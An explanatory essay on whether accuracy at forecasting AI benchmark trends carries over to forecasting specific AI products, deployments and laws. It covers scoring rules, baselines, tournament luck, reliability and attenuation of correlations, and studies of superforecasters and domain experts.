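# Does skill at forecasting AI trends carry over to forecasting specific AI deployments?

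## Trend questions, deployment questions and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means putting numbers and dates on future developments in AI, such as the best model's score on a test by December, the probability that a bill will become law, or the share of working hours in which people will use a chatbot. Because each forecast has a date, anyone can check it later. Some people have good records of forecasting benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems with published scores. But a hospital manager choosing software usually wants to know whether staff will use it, and an official drafting a rule usually wants to know what the rule will change. They may know who was right about benchmarks, but whether that is a reason to believe the same people about a product or a law is a separate question.

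### The two kinds of question

A trend question is about a broad measure of AI progress, such as the best score on a benchmark or the computing power used in the largest training run. AI Digest asked 421 people several such questions in a survey about 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers. One question was about the best score at the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Another was about OSWorld, a set of 361 simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

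A deployment question is about what happens as AI is used and regulated, such as how many people use a product, how much it earns, what a trial of it finds, or whether a law passes and what the law does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey, LEAP, whose members forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030, and what share of US work hours generative AI would assist.

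A developer can raise a benchmark score by releasing a better model. For the driverless share of trips to rise, companies must also build the cars, city after city must allow them, and passengers must choose them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, compared AI to a battery in which capabilities build up faster than the world discharges them. His forecast for 2027 was 2.2% of trips, while the median expert on the panel forecast 7.3%. Mayland guessed that he had given more weight to regulation and physical obstacles than the panel had.

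Every question also needs a resolution, the ruling on what the answer turned out to be. LEAP members forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Mayland read the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, and found that it waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. An AI system could therefore produce a correct proof, and the answer for that year would still be no. Reading rules this closely takes no knowledge of AI, and it helps with both trend and deployment questions.

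Some questions have features of both types. AI Digest, for example, asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This is a deployment question because revenue depends on customers, but adding up three companies reduces the effect of any one product, and a forecaster can extrapolate the total's growth much as they would extrapolate benchmark scores. A correct forecast is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster can predict whether a particular product will sell.

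OpenAI's ratings of its own models are harder to classify as trend or deployment questions. The company graded its models from low to critical in four areas of risk, and respondents gave the probability that each grade would rise. The grades depend on what the models can do, which is a matter of trend, but also on what OpenAI decides to publish. Some respondents reasoned about the company's motives for under-reporting. OpenAI removed the persuasion category during the year, so that question was never resolved. Epoch AI treated both the ratings and the revenue figure as measures of AI's wider effects. Counting either as a trend question would change the comparison, even with the same forecasts.

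### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer is the extent to which accuracy on trend questions goes with accuracy on deployment questions. The term covers three claims. The first is that a group of forecasters, as a whole, is as accurate on deployment questions as on trend questions. The second is that individuals who forecast benchmarks better than their peers also forecast products and laws better. The third is that knowing where benchmarks are heading improves a deployment forecast.

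Group accuracy and the ranking of individual forecasters can each carry over without the other. If a hundred people forecast ten benchmarks and ten product launches, their median could be equally close on both, because individual errors cancel, even if the ten best forecasters on benchmarks are scattered throughout the ranking for products. Or everyone could do much worse on the products while the same ten people stay at the top.

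One way to test whether trend knowledge is useful would be to give all hundred forecasters the true benchmark scores a year early and see whether their product forecasts improved. The forecasts might not improve even if the same ten people led both lists, since people who read the rules and past frequencies carefully tend to do well on any forecasting question. It is also possible that the scores would help people who know a product's market, but that the best benchmark forecasters know nothing about that market.

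Researchers can investigate this last claim with conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. If people agree about the trend but disagree about what follows from it, better trend forecasts will do little to resolve their disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found something close to this. The surveyed experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they held different views on the pace of AI progress. This is indirect evidence, since disagreement is not the same as error and the study concerns whole economies rather than specific deployments. But it gives some reason to doubt that a good benchmark forecast helps much in forecasting deployments.

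Someone deciding whether to trust a particular forecaster needs the claim about ranking, someone reading a panel's median needs the claim about group accuracy, and someone deciding whether to pay for benchmark forecasts at all needs the claim about usefulness.

### Scoring a forecast

Most tournaments grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 0.6 scores 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster receives the larger penalty for being wrong. Answering 0.5 always scores 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test of people and language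 models, treats as the score of an uninformed forecast.

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the average score over many such events is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The part (p − q)² is zero when the forecaster states the true probability, so neither exaggerating nor hedging improves the average score. The part q(1 − q) remains even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. It is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 5% chance.

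Scores in squared units are hard to picture, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) translates them into probabilities. Superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, averaged 0.086 on ForecastBench. A person would get the same score by giving about 71% to everything that happened and 29% to everything that did not.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration is a useful check but a poor measure of knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the election of a pope from 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but shows no knowledge of who is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives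 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% candidates won, but its average Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

Many AI questions have a numerical answer instead of a yes or no, and forecasters often answer them with a range. Interval coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the true value; 80% ranges should contain it 80% of the time. In the AI Digest survey, 130 people gave a valid 80% range for the year's best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and 70.0% of those ranges contained the final score. This shortfall is only weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow, because all 130 were for the same number and a single surprise can make most of them miss. Coverage over many separate questions is better evidence,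 but the width of the ranges still matters because anyone can reach full coverage with uselessly wide ones.

### Why raw scores mislead

Suppose Ana forecasts whether bills will pass. Each has a 5% chance, and she says 5% every time. Ben forecasts whether products will reach a sales target, which half of them do, and he has learned enough about them to average a Brier score of 0.20.

| | Ana, on the bills | Ben, on the products |
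|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.20 |
| Average of other forecasters on the same questions | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Difference (below zero is better) | 0 | −0.05 |

Ana's raw score is four times better than Ben's, even though she knows only what usually happens to such bills. The bottom row is a relative score, which compares a forecaster with others on the same questions and so removes most, but not all, of the difference in difficulty. Perfect forecasts would have beaten the others by only 0.0475 on Ana's bills, compared with 0.25 on Ben's questions.

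Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier scores by skipping uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability is between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even when she knows the probability exactly. A good raw average on benchmark questions may therefore reflect a preference for near-certain outcomes. The choice of questions can have a very large effect on scores. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), an analysis of seven language models, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. Human forecasters probably differ from one another more than these models do, so the split could be quite different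 for them.

There are several ways to compare a forecaster with others. The forecasting site Metaculus computes a Peer score, which is the average difference between one person's score and everyone else's on the same question, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Those scores are based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, whereas the Brier score uses the squared error. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of tournament forecasts, compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11, all by different people. This also accounts for timing, because people who forecast later have seen more news.

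When people answer entirely different questions, an analyst has to estimate how hard each question was and adjust for it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger do this for ForecastBench in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They note that the superforecasters in their data and GPT-4.5, one of the leading models, had no questions in common, so the comparison between them depends entirely on other models. The same problem would arise if some people forecast only benchmarks and others forecast only laws.

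The Peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero. Relative scores like these can show whether the same people lead on both kinds of question, but not whether the group as a whole did worse on one kind. That requires comparing the group's forecasts with a simple baseline. The simplest is no change, which repeats the latest known value. A more demanding baseline continues the trend.

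Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. A forecast of no change would keep the share at 0.27% in 2027, while doubling every year would raise it to 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, exactly as Mayland forecast. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which means the share would triple every year, and 20% for 2030, which means growth of only about 40% a year after 2027. If the 2027 share is near 2%, assuming annual doubling will have been more accurate than the panel. Panels sometimes forecast less growth than the trend implies. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, whereas extending the past trend gives 6.8%.

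A baseline's accuracy depends on its starting value. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so no-change forecasts made before and after the announcement could differ twelvefold. LEAP members who forecast the share of work hours were shown a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the source paper implies about 4.1%. A new product or law often has no past data series, so the forecaster has to rely on how often similar products caught on or similar bills passed, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones are similar.

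### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from a geopolitical forecasting contest that the US intelligence community sponsored. The winning team put each year's best performers together in elite groups, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) recount in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. After the first year, the team selected the top 2%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Some of any year's top 2% will have been lucky, and their accuracy should fall later, but Mellers and colleagues report that the group kept its accuracy for two more years. Good Judgment Inc., which runs a public forecasting site, later began certifying a small number of its most accurate users as superforecasters.

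Most superforecasters earned the title by forecasting geopolitics. Anyone who trusts their forecasts about AI benchmarks or products is assuming that forecasting skill carries over between subjects.

A domain expert is a person chosen for professional knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. LEAP's organisers looked for people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and ended up with 339 experts alongside 60 superforecasters. Members could recommend others, and 1,000 academic citations were enough to qualify a recommended candidate. Experts did not need a record of accurate forecasts. A machine-learning researcher is a domain expert on FrontierMath but close to a layperson on how cities license taxis, and LEAP's expert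 median includes that researcher's answers on both.

A person who was right about last year's benchmarks may have neither a tournament record nor a professional position. AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through posts on X and a newsletter, and they could rank highly without either credential.

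## What theory says about whether the skill should carry over

Someone who forecast last year's benchmarks well may have used habits that work on any subject, such as checking how often similar things have happened before. They may also have relied on knowledge of AI models that is little use for forecasting a law. Theory gives reasons to expect that both contribute. The two are hard to tell apart from people's records because most people have answered too few questions for their scores to show much about their skill.

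### Habits that work on any subject

A careful forecaster starts from how often similar events have happened (the base rate), adjusts for the case at hand, and updates the forecast as news arrives. If these habits explain most of the difference between good and bad forecasters, the people who rank highest on trend questions should also rank high on deployment questions.

People can learn some of these habits quickly. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues tested a training course of less than an hour during four years of geopolitical tournaments. Trained participants had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those of a control group. Someone who would otherwise average 0.20 would score between 0.178 and 0.188 with that improvement. The course covered base rates, updating and learning from mistakes, but it also taught people to analyse political actors, so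 general habits may account for only part of the gain.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020) that more accurate forecasters revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. Anyone can do this, whether they are forecasting a benchmark or a bill. But the frequent updaters also tended to know more about the subject, and that knowledge might not help them with other subjects.

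*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* gives some evidence that good reasoning looks similar across questions. A language model rated forecasters' written explanations on 60 patterns that do not depend on the topic, such as use of past frequencies or extreme confidence. A combined rating correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.51 in one tournament and 0.46 in an independent study. The same signs of good reasoning were therefore associated with accuracy in both, but this does not show that the same people would be the most accurate in both.

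General mental ability may also matter. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) predicted forecasting accuracy from tests of reasoning and skill with numbers. Their model represents each person's proficiency as a single number, a simplification they call "surely incorrect" but useful for prediction.

Some parts of accuracy may carry over better than others. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, divide the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, which depends on how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Because people can be well calibrated without any expertise, Foster and Hart look for expertise in the refinement part. Suppose ten products launch and three of them reach their sales target:

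| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 30% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Optimistic insider | 90% for five products, including the three successes; 30% for the rest | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated insider | 60% for the same five; 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The generalist scores as well as the optimistic insider, even though only the insider can tell which products are more likely to succeed. A good benchmark forecaster who starts forecasting products is probably in the generalist's position at first. Even to score as well as the generalist, they need to find out that about three in ten such products succeed.

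### Capability as a limit on deployment

Knowing the trend can also help directly, since a company cannot sell a system that does something no system can do. If a deployment needs a new capability, then

P(deployment) = P(capability) × P(deployment, given the capability).

Suppose one forecaster gives the capability a 90% chance and another gives it 50%. If both think a product would then follow with 80% probability, their deployment forecasts are 72% and 40%. If both put the chance of a product following at only 10%, the forecasts are 9% and 5%, and their disagreement about the trend hardly matters. Trend knowledge is therefore most useful when the missing capability is the main obstacle to deployment. Once models can do the job, a higher benchmark score may change little, and the forecaster needs to know about prices or regulation instead.

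### Why deployments may need different knowledge

Many actors contribute to most trends, while a deployment can depend on a few decisions. Suppose five companies each have an independent 40% chance of releasing a model that passes a certain benchmark score this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, while the chance for any one named company is 40%. A forecaster who knew both probabilities exactly would average a Brier score of 0.07 on questions about whether any of the companies will succeed and 0.24 on questions about a named company. Questions about a named product are like those about a named company, since one executive can cancel the product.

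Totals and averages are easier to forecast for a similar reason. If 100 firms of equal size make independent spending decisions, many of the surprises cancel, and the uncertainty in their average is a tenth of the uncertainty about a single firm. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe the opposite case, in which a few chance events have enormous effects. Their example is that the twentieth century would surely have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls.

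The aggregation argument does not apply to every trend question. A single company decides how much computing power to use in the largest training run, and a single OpenAI announcement accounted for the early jump in the best FrontierMath score. Conversely, the answers to some deployment questions, such as the share of work hours in which people use AI, depend on millions of decisions. Surprises also cancel out only if they are independent, but a chip shortage would hold back every company at once.

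The argument is also mainly about how accurate forecasters are as a group, because more skilled forecasters can still do better than others when outcomes are hard to predict. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where a skilled player makes better bets without winning every hand.

Forecasts of AI trends and of specific deployments also rely on different data. Many benchmarks have a series of dated scores that a forecaster can extend. A new product has no history, so the forecaster has to choose earlier products as a guide. That takes knowledge of markets more than of models, although products that catch on often follow similar adoption curves. The difference is smaller for new benchmarks, which also lack a history.

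The two kinds of forecasting also differ in feedback. According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop skilled intuition only where there are reliable cues to what will happen and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A benchmark forecaster can check a forecast soon after each major model release. Someone forecasting the effect of a law may wait years and still be unable to separate that effect from everything else that changed. More practice does not always solve this, because experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

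Even plentiful feedback can mislead people. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* calls an environment "kind" if the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they use it, and "wicked" if it does not. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Product forecasters could be misled in a less extreme way if they learn mostly from news coverage. They will hear more about products that succeeded than about those that quietly disappeared, and may come to expect too many successes.

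Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters do better with rain than with hail. Financial analysts may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially, but not whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals often feel just as confident at the tasks they have no skill in, so their confidence is a poor guide to where their expertise ends. A benchmark forecaster who sounds equally sure about a product may be making the same mistake. But their paper is about intuitive judgement, and forecasters who look up past cases and do calculations rely less on intuition.

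Research on mental training is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. *Cognitive Training*, a review of meta-analyses, found no "far transfer", meaning that practice on one kind of task did not improve performance on very different tasks. By analogy, years of forecasting benchmarks might not make anyone better at forecasting laws. But the best benchmark forecasters could still be better than others at forecasting laws, because they may have been careful or good with numbers before they forecast either.

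### How much a perfect trend forecast would help

The usefulness of trend knowledge depends on how much of the uncertainty about a deployment comes from the trend. Let Y be the logarithm of an outcome, such as a product's number of users. Suppose that

Y = T + D,

where T is the part due to the general trend in AI and D is the part due to the particular deployment. Assume that the two are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6. These figures are only illustrative. Because the variances of independent parts add up, the standard deviation of the total is

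√(0.3² + 0.6²) = √0.45 ≈ 0.67.

Someone who knew the trend, T, perfectly would still be uncertain about D, so the standard deviation would fall only to 0.6, a reduction of 11%. Suppose the central forecast is 10 million users and the logarithm of the number of users is normally distributed. Without trend knowledge, the outcome would fall between 5.1 and 19.6 million about two-thirds of the time. With perfect trend knowledge and the same central forecast, that range would narrow to between 5.5 and 18.2 million.

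If the trend part has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the deployment part has one of 0.3, knowing the trend perfectly cuts the total uncertainty from 0.67 to 0.3, or by 55%. The range then narrows to between 7.4 and 13.5 million users. This split may be more realistic for the combined revenue of several AI companies.

The two parts may also be correlated. Better models could make customers more willing to try a product, so a high T would tend to come with a high D. With a correlation of 0.5 and the original standard deviations, the standard deviation of the total rises to 0.79. Someone who knows T and how the two parts are related can reduce this by 35%, to 0.52. But rapid progress could also alarm regulators or persuade customers to wait for the next model. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of the total is 0.52, and knowing T doesn't reduce it, because the trend's direct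 benefit and its side effects cancel exactly. Knowing T can even make the forecast worse if the forecaster wrongly treats the parts as independent. The typical error is then 0.6, compared with 0.52 for someone who ignores the trend.

### Luck in short records

Whether the ranking of individuals carries over is a question that needs data to answer, but luck has a large effect on forecasting scores. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is wrong by 10 percentage points on every question. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. The perfect forecaster always scores 0.25, and the other, who says 60% each time, averages 0.26, which is only 0.01 worse. Luck moves each of the second forecaster's scores up or down by 0.10. The worse forecaster therefore has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 questions,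 and a 2% chance over 400. Over five questions, the worse forecaster wins whenever at least three of the events happen, which is half the time.

MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two forecasters when nobody knows the true probabilities. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than about 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. Over five questions, the gap must exceed about 0.09.

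A large contest is even less reliable for identifying the best forecaster than a comparison of two. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) reports simulations of tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won. They gave nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction on most questions. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant. When Aldous made every contestant less accurate, the better ones won more often, though less often than one might expect. Aldous assumed that contestants err independently but notes that people who see the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, so real contests may work differently.

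An analysis of a real contest also found a large role for luck. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) kept the forecasts of 57 participants for 64 matches and simulated new results. Even when the simulation treated the actual winner's forecasts as the true probabilities, that person came first only 28% of the time. The contest would have needed about 576 matches to give them a 95% chance of winning, and few people have forecast that many AI benchmarks.

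### How noise hides a real correlation

The reliability of a score is how far it reflects lasting skill instead of luck, on a scale from 0 to 1. When two scores are unreliable, the correlation between them is lower than the correlation between the underlying skills:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

This is the attenuation formula. Reliability rises as people answer more questions. If one question has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k similar questions:

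reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose r is 0.05 for both trend and deployment questions and the true correlation between the two skills is 0.8, so most of the skill carries over. Both inputs are illustrative, but a low r for a single question is plausible. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* examined a geopolitical tournament in which past accuracy correlated at 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.70 with scores over a whole season.

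With five trend questions, the reliability is 0.25/1.20, or 0.21. With two deployment questions it is 0.10/1.05, or 0.10. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is then

0.8 × √(0.21 × 0.10) ≈ 0.11.

A researcher who saw 0.11 might conclude that the two skills have little to do with each other. Most studies would not even distinguish it from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation ρ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

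3 + (2.8 / artanh ρ)²

forecasters, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That comes to some 600 people. A study of 100 people would miss the correlation about four times out of five.

| Trend questions | Deployment questions | Expected correlation | Forecasters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.11 | about 600 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.28 | about 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.41 | about 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.67 | about 15 |

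The number of forecasters needed depends heavily on the assumed reliability of a single question. The study with five trend and two deployment questions needs about 190 forecasters if that reliability is 0.10, and about 3,400 if it is 0.02.

Researchers can use the attenuation formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is too imprecise to be useful when a study has very few questions. With five trend questions and two deployment questions, they would have to multiply both the observed correlation and its margin of error by about seven. If 100 forecasters showed a correlation of zero, the margin of error would be about ±0.2 before the correction, and the corrected result would be compatible with any true correlation from −1 to 1.

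### When everyone forecasts the same outcome

These sample sizes are probably too optimistic, because the calculation treats each forecaster's luck as independent. In a survey, everyone who answers a question faces the same outcome. For example, hundreds of people may answer AI Digest's revenue question, and the same revenue figure determines all their scores.

Suppose some respondents are optimistic about everything to do with AI. If both benchmark scores and revenue turn out higher than most people expected, the optimists will rank near the top on both questions. The two rankings will then be correlated, which will look like skill carrying over even if the optimists have no special skill. If revenue had turned out low instead, the same forecasts would have produced a negative correlation. Adding more respondents would make either result look more certain, but no more likely to hold for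 the next product.

The problem also affects group accuracy. Suppose each person's error on a question, measured in logarithms, is the sum of an error that everyone shares and a personal error, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With N people who all answer Q unrelated questions, the standard deviation of the group's average error is

√(0.25/Q + 0.25/(NQ)).

For ten people and one question, this is 0.52. With 400 people it falls only to 0.50, because adding respondents doesn't remove the shared error. If 100 people answer four questions each, the survey still collects 400 answers, but the figure falls to 0.25.

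Psychologists have the same difficulty when many participants respond to the same few words or pictures. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a limit, which may be low if there are few items. Researchers therefore need to treat both the people and the items as samples. They often analyse the two separately, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, warns that this does not keep false positives at their intended rate.

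The number of questions can also overstate the amount of evidence if their outcomes depend on the same event. Ten questions about one company's products may provide little more evidence than one if a single decision by that company, such as a price rise, would change all ten answers.

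## How well forecasting skill holds across subjects in general tournaments

Forecasting tournaments outside AI have much longer records than the AI surveys, with hundreds of questions and several years of results. They show clearly that some people are consistently more accurate than others. But most tournaments give each person a single score across politics, economics and security questions, so they show less about whether a forecaster who is accurate on one subject is also accurate on another.

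### Accuracy from one season to the next

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* compares forecasters' scores across the four seasons, from 2011 to 2015, of the geopolitical contest that produced the first superforecasters. The researchers paired each season with the next. They included forecasters who had at least five scored questions in the earlier season, and at least five in the later season for which they wrote an explanation of ten words or more. The three pairs had 270, 209 and 511 forecasters, and the correlations between their earlier and later scores were 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71.

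No other measure predicted the later score as well. The size of a person's updates (smaller is better) correlated with it at 0.57, a language model's rating of their explanations at 0.55, and the number of forecasts they made per question at 0.52. The researchers also improved group forecasts by taking the first thirty forecasts on each question and keeping only those from the people with the best past scores. This gave some of the clearest gains in accuracy, especially when they averaged the forecasts. The median was harder to improve because bad forecasts already have little effect on it.

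A forecaster's record predicts the accuracy of any single forecast much less well. The correlation was only 0.13, and the best predictor, the rating of the explanation written for that forecast, reached only 0.16. Luck keeps both figures low. By the attenuation formula, correlations of 0.13 and 0.70 together imply a reliability of about 0.02 for a single forecast (0.13² / 0.70), less than half the 0.05 assumed in the earlier example of five trend and two deployment questions.

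The 0.70 correlation probably overstates how stable accuracy is. The researchers multiplied each person's average score by the share of the season's questions that the person answered, so that unanswered questions counted as average performance. If two people both beat the average by 0.5 standard deviations on the questions they answer, but one answers 80% of the questions and the other 20%, their scores are 0.40 and 0.10. If they keep answering at those rates, the first will rank higher every season even though they are equally accurate. The adjustment prevents people from reaching the top with a few lucky answers, but part of the correlation may therefore reflect persistent effort. Some of the top performers' later accuracy may also have come from their teammates in the elite groups.

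### Why a stable ranking is not yet transfer

A person's overall score can stay the same from year to year even if none of their skill carries over between subjects. Suppose half the questions in a contest are about elections and half are about inflation. Maria beats the average forecaster by 0.4 standard deviations on elections and is average on inflation, while Tom does the reverse. Both score 0.2 overall every year. Someone who saw only the overall scores would think both were good forecasters, and wouldn't know that Maria would be only average if the contest dropped elections.

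In a large group, too, overall scores could correlate strongly between seasons even if skill at forecasting elections were unrelated to skill at forecasting inflation, because each person would apply the same two skills to the same mix of questions each season. A correlation of 0.70 is therefore compatible with individuals' rankings carrying over between subjects completely or not at all.

Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by scoring each subject separately. They would correlate people's election scores in one season with their election scores in the next, and separately with their inflation scores. If the election correlation were 0.50 and the inflation correlation 0.45, nearly all of the skill would carry over. If the inflation correlation were 0.10, most of the skill would be specific to elections. Luck lowers both correlations, so their ratio (0.9 in the first case and 0.2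 in the second) gives a rough estimate of the true correlation between the two skills, provided that the scores on both subjects are about equally reliable. For AI, researchers could compare forecasters' scores on benchmark questions in one year with their scores on benchmark questions and on product questions in the next.

Staying near the top of the geopolitical contest took more than knowing a lot about one country's election, because each season brought new events. Merkle and colleagues cite research on the contest as evidence that some people forecast accurately "across domains". But those domains have a lot in common. Someone who follows international news closely is prepared for most questions about elections, sanctions and trade, but not for a question about how quickly hospitals will adopt a piece of software.

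### Tests that pick out good forecasters

If forecasting skill is partly general, a test with no news content should detect it. Merkle and colleagues recruited 170 people on Facebook and gave them short tests, such as completing number series, reading graphs and solving visual puzzles. The same people then answered 15 forecasting questions about economics, politics and popular entertainment. The researchers used these results to select the most informative tests. They report that, in a second study with more than 1,000 participants, scores on those tests were strongly related to forecasting accuracy.

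A number puzzle contains no information about politics or films, so this result is good evidence for a general component of skill. It is weaker evidence about how far that component extends, because every forecasting question was about the future value of a time series. Extending a series is much the same task whether the numbers are prices or ticket sales, and it is also the usual task in benchmark forecasting. People who do well on such tests may therefore be good at trend questions in many subjects but have no advantage in forecasting a new product that has no past data.

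Someone choosing between forecasters with no record on products could reasonably use their written explanations to reject the weakest, but should not expect to identify the strongest. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* sorted forecasters into nine equal groups by the rating of their explanations. The average relative score rose by 0.24 from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third-highest to the highest.

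When forecasters rated the usefulness of one another's explanations, their average ratings correlated with a person's accuracy at 0.40, somewhat below the 0.50 for the language model's ratings of the same explanations. The human raters favoured long explanations. Length alone correlated with their ratings at 0.62, but it had almost no relation to whether an individual forecast was accurate.

### Specialists inside and outside their field

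The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested transfer in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by comparing specialists' forecasts about their own field with their forecasts about other fields. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They were hardly more accurate inside their field than outside it, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends outperformed them.

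The experts were only slightly less accurate on unfamiliar subjects than in their own fields. This doesn't show that a benchmark forecaster's skill would carry over to products, because the experts forecast poorly even in their own fields. They also knew something about the other fields, since most would have followed them in the news. Undergraduates who had read only short briefings did clearly worse. Some knowledge of a subject therefore helped, but further knowledge soon stopped improving accuracy.

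In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen (2023) found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation but not changes to national borders. They graded forecasts that both groups had made in 1988 and 1997 about the chances of these events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One possible reason for the difference is that a nuclear programme takes years of work and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise, while many of the border changes of the 1990s resulted from the sudden collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

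Proliferation and borders both belong to international security, so the value of expertise can differ even between closely related questions, and it may also differ between AI deployments. A specialist in drug regulation could probably tell from the paperwork that an AI-designed medicine was close to approval, which is similar to the proliferation case. Forecasting whether a chatbot will suddenly become popular may be more like the border case, and a generalist might do it almost as well as a specialist.

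Long-range comparisons like this one are rare because few old forecasts are precise enough to grade. A review of long-range forecasting by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy includes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score it without deciding how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

### A million forecasts in twelve subjects

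Prediction markets allow a much larger comparison between subjects. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a 70% chance. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts from three such markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and from the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subjects and looked hours to years ahead. *PNAS* published the study in October 2026, and an earlier version appeared as *The knowability of the future*.

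The forecasts were well calibrated overall, across the platforms and in many of the subjects, according to the abstract quoted in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). The earlier version adds that they became well calibrated early, when little information was available.

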